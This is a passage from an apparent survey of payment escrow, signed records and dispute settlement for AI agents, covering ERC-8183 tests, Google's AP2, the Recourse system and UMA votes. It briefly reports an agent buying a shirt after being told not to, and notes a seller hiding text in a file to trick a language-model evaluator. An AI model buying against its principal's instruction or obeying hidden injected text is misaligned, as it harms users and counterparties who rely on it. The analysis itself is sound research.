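### Tests of the reference contract

*SoK: Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, October 2026) reports tests of the unchanged ERC-8183 contract on a local copy of Ethereum's software. Each job was to compute the hash of one of four documents, so a program could check the answer exactly. The researchers made the evaluator approve wrong answers, reject right ones, stay silent or act late, then repeated the cases with two modified evaluators that ran a checking program.

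| Who controls approval | Payments for wrong work | Payments for correct work | Payments in late cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner of the evaluator's account | 12 of 12 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 12 |
| A checking program that only its operator can start | 0 of 12 | 8 of 16 | 0 of 12 |
| The same program, which the provider can also start | 0 of 12 | 16 of 16 | 0 of 12 |

These results show that the original contract carries out whatever the evaluator decides. They don't estimate how often escrow fails, because the researchers scripted the evaluator's misconduct. Adding a checking program stopped the wrong approvals, but providers that had done correct work still depended on the operator to start the check. All of these providers were paid only when they could start it themselves.

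The late cases exposed a race between approval and refund. The reference code lets the evaluator approve work after the deadline if nobody has claimed the refund, so the result depends on which transaction goes through first. A buyer's agent seeking a refund should claim it as soon as the deadline passes. Both modified evaluators avoid the race by refusing to approve work after the deadline.

Checking the work on the blockchain costs more than an ordinary approval. It used between 3 and 21 times as much gas, Ethereum's unit of computation. The largest document was only 42 kilobytes, so hashing a big dataset this way would be impractical.

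An escrow program could check a short proof, produced on another computer, that the agreed work is complete. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a system that holds the payment until the agent supplies such a proof, then releases the money without asking the client. A third party that both sides trust runs the checking software. This prevents the client from withholding the money and the provider from collecting it early, but the two sides must first define "complete" precisely enough for a program to check.

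For the data-cleaning job, the enclave program described earlier could count the planted errors that remain and send the contract a signed result.

A rigid check can also block payment for correct work. Sun and colleagues had eight language models do eight hashing tasks each. All 64 attempts computed the right answer, but nine submissions broke the required format and would have earned nothing. Eight of the nine came from one small model, Qwen3.5 4B. A slightly more tolerant rule, which ignored text around the answer without changing the answer itself, accepted all 64.

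When no program can check the work, a language model can act as the evaluator, but it may not be accurate enough. Sun and colleagues had models judge 120 answers to general requests and compared the results with human ratings. Qwen3.5 9B approved 19 of the 72 answers that human raters had found inadequate, and withheld approval from 19 of the 48 good ones. In the escrow condition, this makes q, the chance of catching bad work, about 0.74 and e, the chance of a wrongful finding, about 0.40.

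The seller in the data-cleaning job would then need $176 at stake, including the $100 price, and an honest seller would expect to lose $70 of it to mistakes, more than its $40 profit. As with bonds, honest sellers can stay in business only if e is no more than 0.4 times q. The best of the four Qwen models with published figures was exactly at that limit. Three of the four were small models, and rating general helpfulness is vaguer than checking a contract, so a stronger model checking precise terms could do better.

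### Guarantors in an anonymous market

Anonymous traders were using escrow before agents needed it. *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* (Jeannot, Marion and colleagues, 2026) examines 491 threads posted between January 2020 and August 2025 on exploit.in, a Russian-language cybercrime forum. Traders there can't take a dispute to court, and the forum's norm is to deal "strictly through guarantor", a third party that holds the payment and settles disputes.

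Moderators enforce the norm by closing the threads of sellers who break it. To reopen a thread, the seller has to post a security deposit, which Jeannot and colleagues put at $500 to $1,500 in one passage and $1,000 to $1,800 in another. Some buyers also apply pressure by asking in public why anyone would deal with a seller who has neither a reputation nor a deposit, and one criticised a seller for bypassing the forum's escrow.

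This is good evidence that people with no legal protection will accept the cost of guarantors and deposits, but weaker evidence that these arrangements stop cheating. Jeannot and colleagues saw posts, not completed deals, and had no similar market without guarantors for comparison. Experienced members still estimated that most sellers of the service in question were scammers or did poor work. Buyers with a single job were especially exposed to fraud because they had no long-standing relationship with a trusted seller.

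The deposits were also small compared with what some sellers charged. One seller asked for $3,000 a month, well above the largest deposit that Jeannot and colleagues report, so the deposit alone might not deter that seller from taking a month's payment and disappearing. Having a guarantor hold the payment removes most of that gain.

A guarantor has a reason to be honest that the traders lack. The buyer and seller may meet only once, but the guarantor hopes to handle many more deals and could lose that business if it cheats.

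### Custodians that take the money

That restraint can fail when the custodian holds a lot of money. Schwartzbach describes anonymous online markets that lost all the funds in escrow to hackers, and others whose operators stole the funds and closed the site. The victims could rarely recover anything.

Suppose an escrow service handles 1,000 jobs a week at $100 each, charges $2 per job and holds each payment for a week. At any time it holds $100,000 of other people's money, equal to 50 weeks' fees. If it released each payment after a day, it would hold only about $14,300, or seven weeks' fees. Quick release therefore makes running off with the money less tempting, but it also gives buyers less time to find faults.

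Escrow in a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, removes the human custodian but not necessarily the risk, because somebody may still control the program. In the ERC-8183 reference code, an administrator can replace the program or raise the fees to 100% of the price. The new rate applies when the evaluator approves a job, even if the client paid in earlier, so a provider whose work is approved could receive nothing.

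The standard doesn't require these powers. Sun and colleagues didn't test misuse of the powers, because they set the fees to zero and assumed an inactive administrator. An agent should check who can change the contract before starting work or paying anything in.

### Delay and public records

Waiting for approval is expensive for busy sellers. If the seller in the earlier example, with 140 open jobs, has to wait a week for each payment, it has $8,400 tied up in the work and another $7,000 in $50 bonds.

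Schwartzbach suggests charging parties for slow responses. Each side posts a deposit and gets it all back if it acts within a reasonable time. After that, the refund shrinks steadily until the final deadline. With a $20 deposit, a reasonable time of one day and a deadline of five days, a party that responds on the third day gets back $10. This encourages quick decisions, but it penalises an honest party whose computer was down.

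Transaction fees make escrow impractical for some small payments. A normal ERC-8183 job takes at least five blockchain transactions: creating the job, setting the price, paying in, submitting the work and approving it. If each costs the 5.5 cents that Xiong and colleagues found for posting a rating on Ethereum, the total is about 28 cents, nearly half of the average x402 payment of 63 cents. On Base, where fees are much lower, the total would be between one and two cents.

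Those transactions are also public. The ERC-8183 reference contract records the addresses of the client, provider and evaluator, the price, the deadline, the job description and the outcome. A drug company that posts its brief there shows competitors what it is buying and what it pays. It could post only a hash of the brief and send the text privately, but its address and the price would still be visible.

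Blockchains with built-in anonymity, such as Monero and Zcash, hide more. But Schwartzbach points out that parties using them can't submit evidence containing personal information without giving up their anonymity, so a fully anonymous version of the wager contract has to settle disputes by coin toss.

A participant in the public discussion of *ERC-8183* proposes designing escrow for the common case, in which nobody complains. The two sides would keep their commitments off the blockchain and post them only if a dispute arose. Most deals would then cost less and be more private, but each side would have to keep its own proof of what the other had agreed to and delivered.

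## Keeping records that can settle a dispute

Suppose the buyer in the data-cleaning job complains that the file is full of errors. The seller might answer that it sent a different file, or that the buyer's agent agreed to a looser standard. A buyer that received good work could also lie. Before anyone takes a bond or refunds a payment, there should be records that neither side can plausibly deny. They have to show who authorised the deal, what they agreed, what the seller delivered, and when.

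### Four records for a $100 job

If anyone changes a single character of a signed document, its digital signature no longer matches. Four signed records cover the job:

1. Authority. The buyer's principal signs a statement that the agent with a given public key may spend up to $100 on cleaning this dataset by Friday. The seller's principal signs a similar one for its own agent.
2. Terms. Both agents sign one document that contains the price, the deadline, a hash of the raw dataset and the test the clean file must pass, such as that at most ten of the 200 planted errors remain. A hash of the secret list of errors stops the buyer from adding new ones later.
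3. Delivery. The seller signs a hash of the finished file, also called a digest, and sends it with the file.
4. Receipt. The buyer's agent hashes the file it received and signs the result.

Each record should also contain a hash of the one before it. In the resulting hash chain, altering an early record breaks its match with every later one. The chain also stops a seller from attaching the receipt for one job to the terms of another.

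Signatures don't prove when anything happened, because the signer sets its own clock. A seller that finishes on Saturday can date its delivery Friday. The terms can therefore require the seller to post a hash of the delivery record to a public append-only log, a list that anyone can read and that its operator can't alter without leaving evidence. The posting proves that the record existed by the time it was posted. One posting can cover thousands of jobs if a service combines their hashes first.

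| Record | Lie it exposes | Problem it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | "I never let my agent spend that" | The agent misunderstood what its principal wanted |
| Terms | "We agreed a different price or test" | The terms were too vague to test |
| Delivery digest | "The file I sent was a better one" | The file is worthless |
| Receipt | "Nothing arrived" | The buyer got good work and refused to sign |
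| Public log | "I delivered on Friday" | The statement was false when the seller posted it |

A seller that only renames the columns can still sign all the right documents on time, and they will all be genuine. The records still help the buyer because they show which file an arbiter should examine and which test the file should pass. The arbiter can then count the planted errors instead of deciding whom to believe.

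A valid signature also shows only which key signed. Linking the key to a person takes identity binding.

### How better records reduce the penalty

Suppose the buyer notices junk 75% of the time and a bond guarantees payment if it proves its case. Without signed records, it can prove 40% of the cases it notices, so the chance of a penalty is 0.3 and it takes a $200 bond to offset the $60 gain from sending junk. If records raise the share it can prove to 80%, the chance rises to 0.6 and a $100 bond is enough. If the $100 price is also held in escrow, records reduce the extra bond needed from $100 to nothing.

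Records are more valuable when honest sellers can lose their bonds by mistake. If the chance of that is 10%, the bond has to be $300 without the records and $120 with them. The records cut an honest seller's expected loss from $30 to $12, so it keeps $28 of its $40 profit instead of $10. Good records should also prevent some of these mistakes. If they lower the error rate to 5%, the bond falls to about $109 and the expected loss to about $5.

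The 40% and 80% are assumptions. Records also can't help a buyer that never notices the junk. In this example, even with perfect proof, the chance of a penalty would be 0.75 and the bond would be $80.

### Missing entries, rewritten logs and friendly signatures

A cheat can leave events out of its records. Cochinescu's rule of slashing sellers that contradict themselves can't catch a seller that keeps no log. A hash chain reveals an entry missing from the middle, but not an event the seller never logged or entries cut from the end. The terms can list the records each side must keep and require the arbiter to assume that a missing record would have counted against the side that should have kept it.

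The buyer can also refuse to sign for a file it has received. The two sides can prevent this by exchanging the file in stages:

1. The seller sends the file in encrypted form.
2. The buyer's agent signs a receipt for the encrypted file.
3. The seller posts the decryption key to the public log, in a form only the buyer can read.

A buyer that won't sign the receipt can't open the encrypted file. If the seller takes the signed receipt and never posts the key, anyone can see that the key is missing. The buyer can still complain if the decrypted file is junk.

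Hash chains offer little protection when a dishonest agent keeps the log. After altering an entry, it can recalculate every later hash in seconds, and the chain will still look valid. It can't do this undetected if it has already given the latest hash to the buyer or posted it publicly, so the terms should require regular postings. A seller that posts every ten minutes can rewrite at most the last ten minutes of entries. A dishonest operator of the public log could still show different versions to different people, so independent witnesses need to compare what they receive.

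Two signatures prove even less when the signers are working together. A buyer and a seller can stage a bad delivery, with flawless paperwork, to defraud a guarantor. If the guarantor charges an $18 fee, pays out $150 and can't recover it from the seller, the pair makes $132. The guarantor can reduce this risk by testing some files itself and limiting how much it will cover for new customers.

### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

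The most detailed public scheme for such records is AP2, which Google announced in September 2025 and has since given to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets sign-in standards. Version 0.2, the current specification, calls its signed permissions "mandates". A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. An open mandate sets limits for a purchase the agent has yet to find, and a closed mandate approves a specific purchase.

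AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets near the stage for no more than $1,000, as soon as they go on sale. If the user won't be present for the purchase, it works roughly as follows:

1. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate, which can list acceptable items and merchants, and an open payment mandate, which can set a budget.
2. A "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code instead of a language model, shows both to the user. The user approves and signs them. They include the agent's public key and should expire as soon as the task allows.
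3. The agent finds the tickets, and the merchant signs the contents and price of the cart.
4. The agent signs closed mandates that contain a hash of that cart.
5. The company that holds the user's card details checks the payment mandates against the limits and issues a payment token. The merchant checks the checkout mandates.
6. The merchant and its payment processor each return a signed receipt containing a hash of the mandate it answers.

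An investigator can later recompute the hashes, and any mismatch shows that a record was altered. The merchant and the buyer's side have also signed the same terms. UCP, a commerce protocol that works with AP2, requires the agent platform's signature to cover both the cart and the merchant's signature. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol* forbids an agent to reuse its open mandates until it receives a signed rejection, because it could otherwise buy twice on one permission. If the agent breaks this rule, the two signed purchases are evidence against it.

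For the data-cleaning job, AP2 would supply the buyer's authority, the terms and proof of payment. Its checkout receipt records the time, an order number and whether the checkout succeeded, but success means only that the merchant accepted the order. The clean file doesn't exist yet, so nobody can hash it, and the two sides would have to add their own hash of the delivered file and a receipt for it. The Virtuals platform covers more of the job. According to *SoK*, its agents sign a "Proof of Agreement", and an evaluator then compares the work with the agreed terms.

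The signatures on AP2 records also may not come from independent parties. In one version, the company that provides the agent signs on the user's behalf, so the mandate is only as reliable as that company's claim that the user agreed. The specification also lets one company perform all five roles it defines, from shopping agent to merchant. A user in a dispute with such a company would have to rely on evidence that the company itself had signed and stored.

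### Who pays for an unwanted purchase

In August 2026 Aashis Luitel, who teaches artificial intelligence at the University of the Cumberlands, criticized these records. Stuff's *An AI agent spent your money* (2026) includes Luitel's example of a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway. The retailer has a valid order, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the instruction.

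Luitel lists five requirements for a record that could settle the matter:

- a verifiable link between the user's account, the agent and the task
- limits specific to that task
- a shared reference that connects the companies' records
- a check against the limits before each action
- records that reveal later changes

AP2 meets some of these, but Luitel points out that it doesn't decide who bears the loss. It also doesn't specify how long companies must keep the evidence or how anyone can retrieve it.

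The criticism is accurate, but AP2's designers never promised to allocate losses. Their documentation describes the records as evidence to help payment networks work out who is liable. If everyone follows AP2, it should also stop the shirt purchase, because the merchant must refuse an order without a suitable checkout mandate and the user never signed one. The purchase could still go through if a provider wrongly signed for the user.

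Retrieving the mandates is a problem even when they are in order. AP2 protects the shopper's privacy by sending the shopping details to the merchant and the payment details to the bank's side. But a bank may then see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised, a problem that PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) describes. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that the card industry's technical body is developing a way for banks and merchants to see what the shopper authorised.

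Allocating the loss is harder when a purchase stays within the signed limits but isn't what the user wanted. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) imagines an agent with a $5,000 holiday budget that books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. The user authorised every payment, and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered. The loss could fall on the user, the agent's provider, the merchant, the platform or the payment company, and Wagman finds no rule for choosing between them.

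Wagman suggests asking who could have prevented the harm most cheaply. The card industry did something similar when it made companies without chip technology bear certain losses from counterfeit cards, giving them a strong reason to upgrade.

In a deal between strangers, this test usually favours a counterparty that relied on the signed limits, because it couldn't see the principal's private instructions. If the seller had to pay for the buyer's misunderstandings, a dishonest buyer could keep the clean file and claim that its agent had misread the request. The buyer's principal and the agent's provider can split the loss. The seller should lose this protection if its messages manipulated the buyer's agent, so it is worth keeping the messages as well as the final terms.

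### Legal duties to keep logs

The European Union's AI Act contains a duty to log what AI systems do, but as of December 2026 it doesn't apply yet. High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu, *Article 12*). Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). Organisations that use such a system must also keep its logs for at least six months (appliedAI Institute).

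These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products such as medical devices, they now start on 2 August 2028. The amended EU law covers systems already in use on those dates only if their design later changes significantly. However, systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

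An ordinary data-cleaning job isn't among the listed high-risk uses, so the duty probably won't cover it even then. Article 12 also requires the logs for spotting risks and monitoring the system, rather than settling disputes. It doesn't require a counterparty's signature or entitle a cheated buyer to a copy. The amendment lets the EU's AI Office order some companies to keep data, but only to check whether they comply with the Act.

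US Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on 21 July 2026. Under a draft summarised by his office (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026), consumers' agents would record their actions in real time and give the records to the user, unless the user has told the agent to delete them. This would help users check on their agents, but a user who planned to cheat the other party could have the evidence deleted. The bill would also have NIST identify or develop standards for auditable delegation. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) lists liability for agents' unauthorised or mistaken actions among the bill's open questions.

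Without a general duty, the parties have to write record-keeping into the terms of each deal.

### What the logs expose

Records detailed enough to settle any dispute are also dangerous to keep. A lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons on agent payments recommends logging everything the agent receives and produces, every payment instruction, and the time of every decision. For the drug company's agent, that log would contain the compound, the highest price the company would pay and the names of its suppliers, so a thief could learn the whole plan from one file. An employer or a government could use the same kind of records to track what a person reads, buys and asks about.

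One remedy is to give outsiders only hashes of the documents, while the buyer and seller keep the originals and produce them if there is a dispute. But anyone can test guesses against a plain hash. There are only 100,000 prices below $1,000 in whole cents, and a computer can hash them all in well under a second. Each side should add a long random number to a document before hashing it, and keep the number with the document. AP2 guards against the same kind of guessing by requiring merchants to sign carts with a method that gives a different result each time.

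A party can also disclose individual entries if it hashes each one separately, with a different random number, and signs the list of hashes. It can later reveal the price and the deadline, and the arbiter can check both against the signed list without seeing the prompt. AP2 uses this technique, so a user who allows purchases from five shops can show each shop only its own name. A cheat might disclose only the entries that help its case, but the arbiter can see that others exist and demand them.

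Fixed deletion dates limit how much a thief can find. Once both sides destroy a document and its random number, the digest left in a public log reveals almost nothing about the contents. The deletion date has to fall after the deadline for complaints. If a quarter of the buyers who could have proved their case discover the junk only after the records are deleted, the chance of a penalty falls from 0.6 to 0.45, and the penalty needed rises from $100 to $133.

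A shared reference number also needs to expire quickly, because even a random number can link a person's activity across services. Luitel recommends showing the reference number only to the companies involved in the task.

The buyer and seller can keep an encrypted backup of the records and split the key between themselves and an arbiter, so that any two of the three can open it. A dishonest seller then can't block an investigation, and the arbiter can't read the records alone. If each holder independently has a 1% chance of having its part stolen in a given year, the chance that thieves get two parts that year is about 0.03%. Requiring all three parts would be safer against theft, but any one holder could then make the backup unreadable by losing its part or refusing to cooperate. A government that can compel two of the holders can still open the backup, so it is best to choose holders in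 different countries.

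## Deciding who cheated

Signed records show which file the seller sent and which test the file had to pass. Someone or something still has to check the file against the test and decide whether to pay the seller, refund the buyer or take the bond. Failing to catch junk lowers q, the chance that a cheat pays a penalty, while rejecting good work raises e, the chance that an honest seller pays it.

Suppose the $100 payment for the data-cleaning job is in escrow. If the decider catches 90% of junk files and wrongly condemns 10% of good ones, the seller needs no bond, because cheating gains $60 but raises the seller's expected loss by (0.9 − 0.1) × $100, or $80. If the decider catches 70% of junk and wrongly condemns 30% of good files, it takes a $50 bond to cancel the gain from cheating. An honest seller then has $150 at stake and expects to lose 30% of it, or $45, to mistakes, which is more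 than the $40 profit on the job.

### Four kinds of decider

| Decider | Speed | Cost | What it can judge | Who might corrupt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program that checks the output | Seconds to minutes | Usually low | Work with an exact test | Whoever writes the test or supplies its data |
| Named evaluator | Minutes for a model, days for a person | Often a share of the price | Almost any work, but not always accurately | A party that bribes it or secretly runs it |
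| Claim that stands unless challenged | Hours to days, plus several days after a challenge | Little, unless someone challenges | Facts that outsiders can check | Anyone, if nobody is watching; big voters, if it goes to a vote |
| Arbitrator or jury | Usually weeks | Often more than a small job is worth | Vague terms, intent and conflicting evidence | Bribed arbitrators; jurors who vote with the crowd |

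A program is the best way to check the data-cleaning job, because it can count the planted errors that remain. It will still miss any fault the test doesn't cover.

The longest record of claims that stand unless challenged comes from Polymarket, a website where people bet on news events. It relies on UMA, a blockchain service, to decide most results:

1. Someone states the result of a bet and backs it with a bond, typically $750.
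2. Anyone can challenge the result by posting an equal bond.
3. If nobody does so in time, the stated result stands.
4. A first challenge can restart the process. A later one goes to a vote of people who hold UMA's tokens.

The challenge window lasts two hours to two days, and a vote takes another two to four days, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026). In *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, Nechepurenko (2026) counted 1,604 challenges to 159,447 proposed results, or about 1%.

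Such a low rate makes the method cheap, but it doesn't prove that the other 99% were right. Traders check a large public bet because they have money on it, but only one person may have a reason to check a private $100 job.

### Recourse: agreeing on the proof beforehand

A dispute is easier to settle if the two sides have already agreed what would count as proof. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a system called Recourse, built on this idea. Recourse covers damage an agent does while it has permission to work in someone else's systems. For example, the seller in the data-cleaning job might work directly in the buyer's live database and delete rows it should have kept.

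Before the agent acts, a program checks the contract for that action. The action is eligible for cover only if:

- it can affect only the resources that the contract names
- a recent backup exists and a recovery program can restore it
- the contract names good enough sources of evidence
- the parties can measure the kind of loss it covers
- the payout formula gives an answer for every outcome
- the bond covers this action as well as all other open ones

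Leaked data, irreversible transfers and damage to a reputation can't qualify, because nobody can reliably undo or measure them. Bindschaedler and colleagues require human approval for actions with those risks.

If an eligible action goes wrong, the recovery program restores what it can before anyone pays. Signed receipts record what the agent changed and what the program restored, and the payout covers only the remaining damage. In the sample contract for a database table, the payout depends on the rows lost and the downtime, and can't exceed $1,000. The operator posts a $10,000 bond.

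Recourse sorts receipts into four grades, according to who vouches for them.

| Grade | Who vouches for the receipt | Where the claim goes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anyone, by replaying the action from public data | Automatic settlement |
| 1 | The provider of the database or other service | Automatic settlement |
| 2 | The agent operator's own software | Arbitration |
| 3 | Only the person making the claim | The default that the contract sets |

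A claim then takes one of four routes:

1. If the contract never met the conditions for cover, the claim is ineligible.
2. If the damage went beyond the named resources or the covered kinds of loss, Recourse excludes it.
3. If the evidence, the recovery record, the payout calculation and the bond are all in order, the claim settles automatically. It uses UMA's method, so someone can still challenge it.
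4. Any other claim goes to an arbitrator, who can't award more than the cap.

### What Recourse achieved in tests

Bindschaedler and colleagues simulated a database with an error-prone agent. Across ten sets of runs, Recourse left 49.8% (±12.6 percentage points) less uncompensated harm than a system with only permission checks and local recovery. One set of results, in the study's units of harm, shows where the improvement came from.

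| | Permission checks and recovery | Recourse | Central escrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from actions that ran | 6,796 | 5,464 | 5,464 |
| Restored | 1,796 | 1,796 | 1,796 |
| Paid from the bond | 0 | 1,198 | 1,198 |
| Left uncompensated | 5,000 | 2,470 | 2,470 |

Uncompensated harm fell by 2,530 units. Payouts accounted for 1,198, and the other 1,332 came from not running some of the harmful actions. So in this set of runs, screening actions beforehand reduced uncompensated harm slightly more than the bond did.

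A trusted central escrow with the same payout rule did exactly as well as the blockchain version, which helps only if the two sides can't agree on a custodian. The blockchain version pays out even if the operator refuses, lets outsiders challenge claims, and keeps a history that survives if the operator disappears. Strangers who already use the same reputable marketplace could more simply have it hold the bond.

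The tests leave Recourse's automatic route largely unproven. The router sent all ten kinds of planted fault to the expected place, but the same team wrote the router, the faults and the expected answers. When the team connected Recourse to real database and code-storage software on its own machine, every receipt was grade 2, so claims based on them would have gone to arbitration.

The cost of a claim is also uncertain. An undisputed claim uses about 1.85 million units of gas. With ether at $3,000, that costs about 6 cents at the gas price the researchers measured on a test network, and $167 to $278 at the much higher gas prices they assume for live networks. None of these figures includes an arbitrator's fee.

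### When a watcher will challenge

Automatic settlement is safe only if someone challenges false claims. Suppose the party making a claim posts a bond b, and a challenger has to post γ times as much. A watcher spends c on checking the claim and puts the chance that it is false at p. If the watcher challenges and is right, it wins b. If it is wrong, it loses γb. On average it gains

pb − (1 − p)γb − c

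which is positive when

p > (γ + c/b)/(1 + γ)

With equal bonds of $100 and a checking cost of $10, γ is 1 and the threshold is 1.1/2, or 0.55. A watcher who thinks a claim is equally likely to be true or false therefore won't challenge it. Cutting the challenger's bond to $20 lowers the threshold to 0.25, but also makes harassing honest claimants cheaper.

Small deals go unchecked because checking doesn't get cheaper as the bond gets smaller. Once c is as large as b, the threshold reaches 1 and no challenge is worthwhile. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Oracle Is Not Enough* that an AI-assisted check costs about 20 cents and five minutes of a person's time costs $1. With bonds of 63 cents, the size of the average x402 payment outside linked clusters, the AI check gives a threshold of 0.66, while the human check is never worthwhile because it costs more than the bond.

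The formula assumes that the watcher's opinion stays the same after checking. If a check instead shows for certain whether a claim is false, the watcher can challenge only the false ones, and checking pays whenever pb exceeds c. With a $100 bond and a $10 check, checking pays when more than one claim in ten is false. If only one in a hundred is false, a check earns $1 on average and costs $10, so nobody checks. Cheats can then make more false claims until the rate approaches one in ten.

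Another problem is that few people know about obscure deals or can judge them. An outsider may need the private terms, the raw data and some expertise to form a view. In one of Bindschaedler and colleagues' simulations, uncompensated loss rose from 3,782 units to 18,853 when claimants inflated their losses and nobody challenged them.

The other party to the deal is the most reliable watcher. If the seller claims that its file is good, a buyer who would recover the $100 price and win the $100 bond should challenge whenever p is above 110/300, or about 0.37. A marketplace could also pay for random checks. Checking one job in twenty at $10 each adds only 50 cents to the average cost of a job, but the seller then needs $1,200 at stake to offset a $60 gain from cheating. Checking half the jobs adds $5 per job and reduces the required stake to $120.

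### The smallest dispute worth filing

A buyer who knows the work is junk may still not complain. Suppose filing a dispute costs $20, which is never refunded, and the buyer has a 0.8 chance of winning. Disputing V dollars then earns the buyer 0.8V − 20 on average, so no dispute under $25 is worth filing.

A seller that knows this can deliver junk on $24 jobs with no chance of a penalty, however large the bond. A 63-cent payment would be worth disputing only if the fee were under about 50 cents.

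If the loser pays the fee, the buyer pays the $20 only one time in five, and the smallest dispute worth filing falls to $5. Buyers can also share a fee if one ruling can cover them all. Fifty buyers who each lost $2 to the same seller have $100 at stake, which makes a $20 fee well worth paying.

### Bribed and captive evaluators

A seller with junk to deliver would gain from paying an evaluator up to $60 to approve it, and a seller that can't do the work would pay up to $100. The evaluator's main reason to refuse is the future business it would lose if someone found out. Sun and colleagues point out that a new evaluator has little business to lose, so a small bribe can be enough even when the escrow holds a lot of money.

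They respond by requiring evaluators to post bonds too. If a job needs t approvals and each false approval has a chance q of costing the evaluator its bond, bribery is unprofitable when each bond is larger than g/(tq), where g is the briber's gain. If the briber gains $60 and q is 50%, a single evaluator needs a bond of just over $120. If three evaluators must all approve, each needs a bond of just over $40, so the total is the same.

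This also works if the seller secretly runs the evaluator, because the seller then loses the bond itself. But two conditions have to hold:

- The forfeited money must go to someone outside the scheme, not to the seller under another identifier.
- Someone else must be able to prove that the approval was false. That is hard for subjective work, where q may be close to zero.

The evaluator should also lose money for rejecting good work. If only false approvals are risky, it can protect itself by rejecting everything, and honest sellers go unpaid.

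Choosing evaluators at random makes it harder to plant one. If one party secretly controls a fifth of the pool, it has a 20% chance of controlling the decision when a job has one evaluator, but only about a 10% chance of controlling a majority when there are three. This protection fails if identifiers are easy to create, because the party can create enough of them to fill most of the pool. Kleros, an online court that runs on a blockchain, picks jurors in proportion to the money they stake, so splitting the same stake among a hundred names doesn't improve anyone's chances. A seller can still try to bribe whoever is chosen, so evaluators need the same bonds as before.

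Bonds don't prevent honest mistakes. A seller might trick a language model into approving a file by hiding text in it, and a larger bond won't make the model harder to fool.

Adding more models may not help much either, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In one test, Qwen3.5 9B approved 19 poor answers. Sun and colleagues then required a second model, Gemma 4 E4B, to agree. It returned a usable vote on 17 of the 19 answers and approved all 17.

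If ρ is the correlation between judges' errors, a panel of n judges is equivalent to about n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5, five judges are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and no panel, however large, is equivalent to more than two.

### Votes that went wrong

In March 2025, Polymarket had a bet, with about $7 million traded, on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. Someone proposed "Yes" although there was no qualifying agreement. Someone else challenged it, but UMA's token holders voted to settle it as "Yes". Polymarket called the vote an unprecedented "governance attack" by a large token holder. Liu and colleagues use the case to show that public evidence isn't enough if the voters can ignore it.

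Traders have a motive for such an attack. Once the true result is clear, bets on the losing side cost almost nothing, but they pay out in full if the vote goes the wrong way.

A few people hold enough tokens to decide a UMA vote. *SoK: Market Microstructure for Decentralized Prediction Markets* (2025) found that five wallets controlled 45.6% of UMA's votes and that the top 13 held more than the 65% needed to win. Smaller voters may also follow a large holder instead of the evidence. UMA penalises those who vote for the losing answer, so honest voters can lose money when a dishonest majority wins.

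An attack is unprofitable only if voters have staked at least the attacker's gain divided by 0.65, so a false result worth $650,000 requires a stake of at least $1 million. Liu and colleagues compared this requirement with the stakes available for 3,029 challenged Polymarket bets and found 24 for which even the combined stakes of all UMA voters were too small. They propose letting anyone post a bond to take a suspicious vote to a trusted reviewer, who could compensate the victims from the dishonest voters' stakes. This would discourage dishonest votes, but it depends on finding a reviewer whom everyone trusts.

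Other disputes have no clear right answer. Polymarket users traded more than $200 million on whether President Zelensky would wear a suit before July 2025. He went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026, *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*). Some traders called this a suit and others didn't. UMA's final ruling was "No". Many traders accused it of bias, but its co-founder denied that anyone had manipulated the vote.

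Penalties for voting wrongly make little sense when reasonable people read the question differently. Voters would disagree in this way about the data-cleaning job if the terms said only that the file should be "clean".

Most disputes are more routine. Liu and colleagues found that 54% of 3,323 votes ended in a ruling that someone had proposed a result too early. Language models may be able to handle many such cases. Wen and colleagues gave five models 259 disputed bets and access to web search, and told them to use only information from before the vote. The best model, DeepSeek V3.1, matched UMA's ruling 89.6% of the time, and GPT-4o matched it 78.4% of the time. These figures measure agreement with the token holders, so a model's correct answer counts as an error when the voters were wrong.

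### Disputes filed out of spite or for leverage

A buyer can also use a dispute to extort money from an honest seller. Suppose each side pays $20 to take part in a dispute, and the arbiter is wrong 20% of the time. Defending good work costs the seller the $20 fee plus a 20% chance of losing the $100 price. This averages $40, the seller's entire profit. If the buyer demanded $30 to drop the complaint, the seller would be better off paying.

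Fee-shifting makes this less attractive. Under Kleros's rules, the winner recovers its fee from the loser's deposit. The seller's expected fee falls from $20 to $4, and the buyer pays whenever the arbiter rules correctly.

A $20 fee is too small to stop a greedy buyer. If a false complaint has a 20% chance of winning back $100, it is profitable unless the buyer risks losing at least $25. A competitor who only wants to freeze the seller's money may accept a larger loss, so it helps to let only the buyer and seller file disputes about private work.

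Raising the deposit also deters honest buyers who are short of money or unsure of their case. A marketplace could ask for a smaller deposit from buyers whose evidence passes an automatic check and a larger one from those who have lost several disputes. Newcomers would have to pay the larger deposit, to discourage buyers from opening new accounts to escape a bad record.

### What arbitration bodies offer

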